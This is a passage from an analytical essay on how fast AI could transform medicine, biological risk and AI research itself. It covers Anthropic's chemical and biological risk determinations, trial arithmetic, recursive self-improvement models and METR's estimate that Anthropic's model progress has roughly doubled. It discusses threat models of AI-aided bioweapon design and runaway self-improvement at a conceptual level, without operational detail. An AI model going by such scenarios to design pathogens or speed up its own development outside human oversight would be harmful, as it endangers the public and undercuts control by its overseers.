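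Anthropic makes the decision itself, and outsiders can check only part of it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment on the forum LessWrong, agrees from the public evidence that the model is unlikely to have reached CB-2, but criticises how Anthropic came to that conclusion. Anthropic relied heavily on the opinions of a small number of experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. It had let outside groups examine the model for other dangers, such as acting on its own, but disclosed no such check for chemical and biological risks. SecureBio had assessed one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, and the review calls for similar assessments for every major model.

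The reviewers also question one of the automatic tests. Human participants had two to three hours for a biological design task, while the model had a budget of a million tokens, about $50. At the wages the reviewers assume, the humans' time was worth at least $300. The model might have done better with a larger budget, and a determined attacker would spend more than $50. Anthropic could easily answer this objection by publishing how the score changes as the budget grows.

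CB-2 is still a better dividing line than novelty alone because it depends on whether AI can replace the people a dangerous project would need. A genome model that designs a new phage therefore does not cross it. But Claude designed its proteins by running other people's specialised models, so testers need to assess a general model together with the tools an attacker could give it.

### Two years out of ten

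Medicine shows how much outside limits can reduce the effect of a better designer. Suppose a new medicine takes ten years to reach approval, with two years spent on design and eight on everything that follows, mostly trials. If AI made design ten times faster, the whole process would still take 8.2 years, and even instant design would only reduce it to eight.

The sum changes if better designs also fail less often. Suppose that one candidate in ten succeeds in trials, that each failure costs three years, and that a company tries candidates one after another. If each candidate succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of failures before the first success is

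(1 − *p*) / *p*.

If candidates are tested one at a time and each failure takes three years, a 10% success rate means an average of nine failures, or 27 years of delay, before the first success. At 20%, the average falls to four failures and 12 years, so doubling the success rate saves 15 years. In practice, companies test several candidates at once, which shortens the wait, but a higher success rate then produces more medicines from the same number of trials. Either way, reducing failures could matter much more than speeding up design.

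Better designs might shorten the trials. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls roughly with the square of the benefit's size, so a drug that works twice as well could in principle be tested on about 500 people instead of 2,000. But regulators would have a good reason to hesitate, because smaller trials are more likely to miss rare side effects. If a drug causes a serious side effect in one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 2,000 people has about an 86% chance of including at least one case, compared with only about 39% for a trial that gives it to 500.

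AI could therefore speed up medicine a good deal more than the simple saving of 1.8 years suggests, without any change in the rules. But there is no evidence yet that AI's designs fail less often in patients. A protein can bind perfectly to its target and still be useless because the target does not drive the disease. Anthropic itself calls a strong binder "just the first step" and says much of the delay in drug development comes from policy and operations. Measuring the failure rate of the new designs will take years of trials.

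### Harm needs no approval

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the social harms of experiments, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, is sound for medicine. But someone who wants to hurt people does not care about those harms or apply for approval.

The same improvement in AI can speed up an unregulated project far more than a regulated one. Suppose a project needs two years of design and one year of making and checking, with no trials or approval stage. Designing ten times faster cuts the total from three years to 1.2, a reduction of 60%, compared with 18% for the medicine. These numbers are invented for illustration.

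Biological defence is also slower than defence against hackers. A software company can release a fix within hours, while a vaccine normally has to go through trials. Narayanan and Kapoor's reliance on defenders therefore looks weakest in biology. Governments can relax their limits in an emergency, as they did in 2020, when regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the outbreak, but by then the disease had spread around the world.

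An attacker's design would still have to work in the physical world, and most of the phage designs did not, even though skilled people built them in a good laboratory. The novices in the trial mostly failed at much more basic work. An attacker would also have to work in secret, without the colleagues and suppliers that an ordinary laboratory can consult. These obstacles do not depend on any regulator, and they are probably the best reason to doubt that a clever design would quickly lead to a catastrophe.

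Robots could weaken the limits that hands-on laboratory work places on AI. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that machines are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. Anthropic says humans carry out all the experiments in its laboratory, but it is investing in ways for AI agents to operate physical devices safely.

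An AI system may not need robots, however, if it can pay a company to do the laboratory work. In the protein project, two commercial companies made and tested Claude's designs. Someone with little laboratory skill could get a design made the same way, so it matters whether such companies know what they are making and for whom. A company that checks its orders can refuse a dangerous one whether a person, a genome model or a general AI system designed it.

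## Faster AI research and slow adoption

Clinical trials and regulators slow the development of new medicines, but AI research has few such limits. A company runs its experiments on its own computers and can usually discard a failed one without harming anybody. If AI speeds up this research, Narayanan and Kapoor must rely on other outside limits. Computing power or data might run short, or people and organisations might be slow to use the results.

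### When improvement feeds on itself

Many technologies help to improve themselves. Engineers have designed computers on computers for decades without the result being called an explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore look for a stricter condition, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. AI progress would meet this condition if it kept speeding up even after AI companies stopped adding researchers and computers.

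Handing all AI research to AI would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, though the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. Improvements tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has taken more and more research, and AI research could face the same problem.

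Cunningham and colleagues study the race between these two effects through algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers find a way to train an equally capable model with less computing. Better methods have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700. Higher efficiency leads to more capable models, which help to find the next improvement. The loop sustains itself if

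*r* × *b* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it is low if improvements are quickly getting harder to find. The term *b* is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models, and *c* is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

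Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes *r* about 1. They put *c* at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The product then exceeds 1 only if *b* is above about 0.15, meaning that each extra point makes research at least about 15% more productive. At that rate, 4.5 points roughly double research productivity, which makes up for the greater difficulty of the next improvements.

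The best figure they could find is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. The true figure is probably lower still, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because faster engineers do not make experiments run faster. But 9% is an average over a period when AI's help was growing, so the most recent points may have raised productivity more than the early ones.

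The result also depends heavily on *r*. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, from 2026, that efficiency rises tenfold a year across all the stages of training. With that number, and all else equal, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. If the engineers are right, the loop would then already be sustaining itself. So the calculation is more useful for identifying what outsiders need to know than for giving them an answer. AI companies publish very little of that information. Nobody outside knows, for example, how much they spend on running AI models for their own research.

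### Where the loop could stall

A real acceleration could still be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but a second tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will probably help most with work whose results are easy to check.

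Computing power could limit AI research from outside. In 2024, OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing for final training runs and nearly all the rest for experiments. Even a thousand AI researchers with excellent ideas would have to wait for chips to test them. There is also evidence that better methods help more in very large training runs. If so, some of them would be of little use until someone built a larger data centre, which requires land, electricity and local consent. In the first three months of 2026, opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

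No AI system can remove limits like these by rewriting its own code, so they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well. It is less clear how much they slow research, because the world's stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, which allows a good deal of progress.

The acceleration might also stay narrow. The loop needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms, so a company's models could improve very rapidly at programming and mathematics but no faster than before at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that narrow progress could become broad if a system found, say, a way to learn new work from a handful of examples. That ability is also one of the ingredients of strong AGI.

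### What people had measured by September

Much of the early evidence about AI's effect on AI research came from AI companies themselves. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, since it measures the amount of code, not its quality.

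Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concludes from the figure that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, provided that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be (Kwa 2026). Other people at METR disagree with him. His assumption about quality is doubtful, because people have little reason to keep code short when a tool lets them write it with almost no effort.

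In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent thought that AI tools had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Asked about the trend, respondents said the tools made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what, so the exact percentage deserves little trust, but such a large rise in six months probably reflects a real change in how the company works. Claude could lead more of the research without speeding it up, though, and that month Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

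In July, Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could do research by itself. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* they gave questions from two unpublished research projects to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who ran those projects rejected both resulting studies. Two cases are very few, and researchers may judge a rival study of their own question harshly. Still, the outcome suggests that AI becomes able to do a study's engineering before it becomes able to judge what makes the study worth having.

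AI's judgement may also be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of how well Claude and human researchers make decisions during AI research. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This does not contradict the result from Kirgis and colleagues, because choosing a good next step is easier than deciding what a whole project should be about.

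### What METR found inside Anthropic

Better evidence came on 5 November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

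METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

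When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell from twofold to 1.4-fold. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was and the twofold estimate too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. AI would have to do about 40% of the work to have that effect, according to the simple formula for partly automated research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. People still controlled the research and mostly used AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that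 fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

These findings go beyond Anthropic's public statements, but they are less of a reversal than they seem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. A reader of the public version could easily have imagined a much smaller number.

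METR could also count models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that nothing had changed except for one jump. The November findings therefore make it much harder to say that AI's effect on AI research is small or just company publicity. They should also make Narayanan and Kapoor somewhat less confident, by their own reasoning about self-improvement.

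In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the August report that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, drew a stronger conclusion from the evidence. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that Anthropic seems to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

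But progress can be twice as fast without being self-sustaining. METR measured Anthropic's speed while the company was still buying computers and hiring people, and did not establish what would happen if it stopped doing so. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but extending a straight line from one year of data assumes that none of the possible limits will start to slow progress.

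Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those two models were less than about five index points apart, a true doubling would clear the threshold of 15% a point. But the staff estimate is both the most dramatic number in the assessment and the least reliable, because it comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

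The models were improving only about twice as fast, not 12 times as fast. Either the staff greatly overestimate the help they get, or they finish their own tasks quickly and then wait for something else, such as experiment results, or both. The second explanation would mean that some limit is already holding research back, though it is hard to tell how much. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but this doesn't rule out bottlenecks that would slow it a great deal.

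Outsiders cannot examine that finding, although it bears most directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces an explanation from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but says that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, but any AI company could cite it to withhold almost anything about its research.

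### From users to working hours

Outside the AI companies, the effects have been much slower to appear. In the 2024 survey cited in *AI as Normal Technology*, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. In a group of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, that would mean 40 people using AI for an average of between half an hour and three and a half hours a week. Even if AI made those hours a quarter more productive, total output would rise by less than 1%.

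The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they used AI had risen steadily, from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace the share would take nearly five more years to reach half, though adoption often speeds up partway through. The Census figure also counts a firm that uses AI for one small task the same as one that uses it for everything. In another survey, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

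Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, but much of the increase in their output doesn't reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while the number of releases, or versions published for people to use, rose by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what a program should do, test it and persuade others to use it. Anthropic's figures show a similar gap, with eight times as much code but about twice the progress. Some of the extra code may have gone into private tools that are never released, so the gap between code written and software used could be smaller than it appears.

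At a conference of historians in November 2026, Vinsel explained why even a useful tool spreads slowly. He said that adoption mostly consists of hearing about a tool and learning to use it. Hype gets people to experiment, but they trust their own experience more and abandon what does not work for them. Early adopters show what is possible, while most people wait until a tool is plainly useful and easy to use. When an employer forces a tool on its staff, Vinsel treats the managers as the adopters.

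He thinks historians already know that AI helps with their research. This strengthens his case, because it means that adoption can be slow even when the tools are useful. But his account begins once a technology is already in use, and he says he has little interest in the ideas of Silicon Valley's leaders and would rather know what happens "on the ground". That focus is sensible for a historian of everyday technology, but it leaves out AI labs, where AI is changing the pace of AI research.

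### Revenue that grows faster than use

AI companies' revenue gives a different impression from the surveys. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing eightfold a year.

Todd points out that this apparent acceleration may come from adding together companies that grow at different speeds. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

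In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. In late September Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. If both figures are right, their combined revenue equalled about a thousandth of world economic output. That is a lot for such new products, though still little for a technology that has supposedly begun to transform the economy.

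Revenue can grow much faster than the number of users because some users spend far more than others. A software company that spends millions of dollars on AI agents and a bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot each count once in the Census figures. Revenue also leaves out much of the value people get from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much money they would want in return for giving up chatbots. Their answers implied a value well above what the companies earn.

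Revenue also affects the research loop, because it pays for chips. If customers had adopted AI so slowly that companies could not afford larger data centres, research would have slowed too. Investors have paid for much of the spending so far, and they could lose patience. But with revenue growing at these rates, a shortage of money seems unlikely to stop the loop soon.

### Whether later systems need the same people

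Slow adoption of today's AI is good evidence about future systems that the same people and organisations would have to adopt, but much weaker evidence about a system used mainly by the company that built it. Anthropic, for example, did not have to persuade any customer before using its unreleased models to work on the next ones.

Cotra raised this possibility long before she read METR's assessment, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 discussion with Narayanan. Cotra, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, feared that companies would use AI mostly to speed up AI and hardware research and make only enough products to keep investors interested. The outside world would see little change for years and then receive a very capable system all at once. Slow adoption in the meantime is what we would expect in this scenario, so it isn't evidence against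 it.

Narayanan agreed that this was a central disagreement. He thinks that whatever happens inside AI companies, the effect on everyone else will be gradual, because much of what a system has to learn comes from doing real tasks for organisations. He also thought the companies had put much more effort into products than they had wanted to, and their revenue since then supports that claim. Anthropic's unreleased models support Cotra's concern that the most capable systems will work out of public view, although the company was also selling a great deal at the time.

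Narayanan and Cotra were partly asking different questions, and each could be right about their own. Narayanan was thinking about when AI would have changed nearly every job, a date that the most cautious hospitals and courts will determine. Cotra was thinking about where AI might first have explosive consequences, which the least cautious user will determine.

Narayanan has a good argument that economic change could still be slow even if AI research speeds up enormously. An AI company with a brilliant system could set up its own law firm or drug company instead of selling to customers, but it would still need licences, suppliers and patients for its trials. A system that managed its own adoption would face the same obstacles. METR's focus on well-specified tasks leaves open the possibility that the acceleration is narrow, in which case the system might also be poor at the messy work of running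 such a business.

That reply depends on the claim that AI has to learn messy work by doing it. Cotra suggested that the claim could fail if a model practised millions of times on games and simulated tasks, and then needed only 10,000 real examples to learn a job instead of 10 million. Narayanan accepted that such a result would count against his view. He said the most convincing experiment would be to develop a practical ability, such as planning a wedding or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in a laboratory. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to do people's shopping, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he does not expect cost to remain an obstacle for long. Outside researchers can try versions of both experiments on released models.

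Cotra also asked Narayanan what he would think if he could see inside the AI companies and found that they were quickly handing decisions to AI, to the point where it led teams, approved purchases and moved large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. METR has since had a partial look inside the companies. It found people in charge and AI mostly assisting them, which falls short of Cotra's scenario, but according to Anthropic's own index, the share of research that Claude leads is rising steeply.

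Narayanan said in the same conversation that if a dangerous change came without warning, the most likely reason would be that people had not measured the right things. For that reason, he and Cotra wanted AI companies to be more open. METR's assessment is the sort of measurement they had in mind, but it covers only one company.
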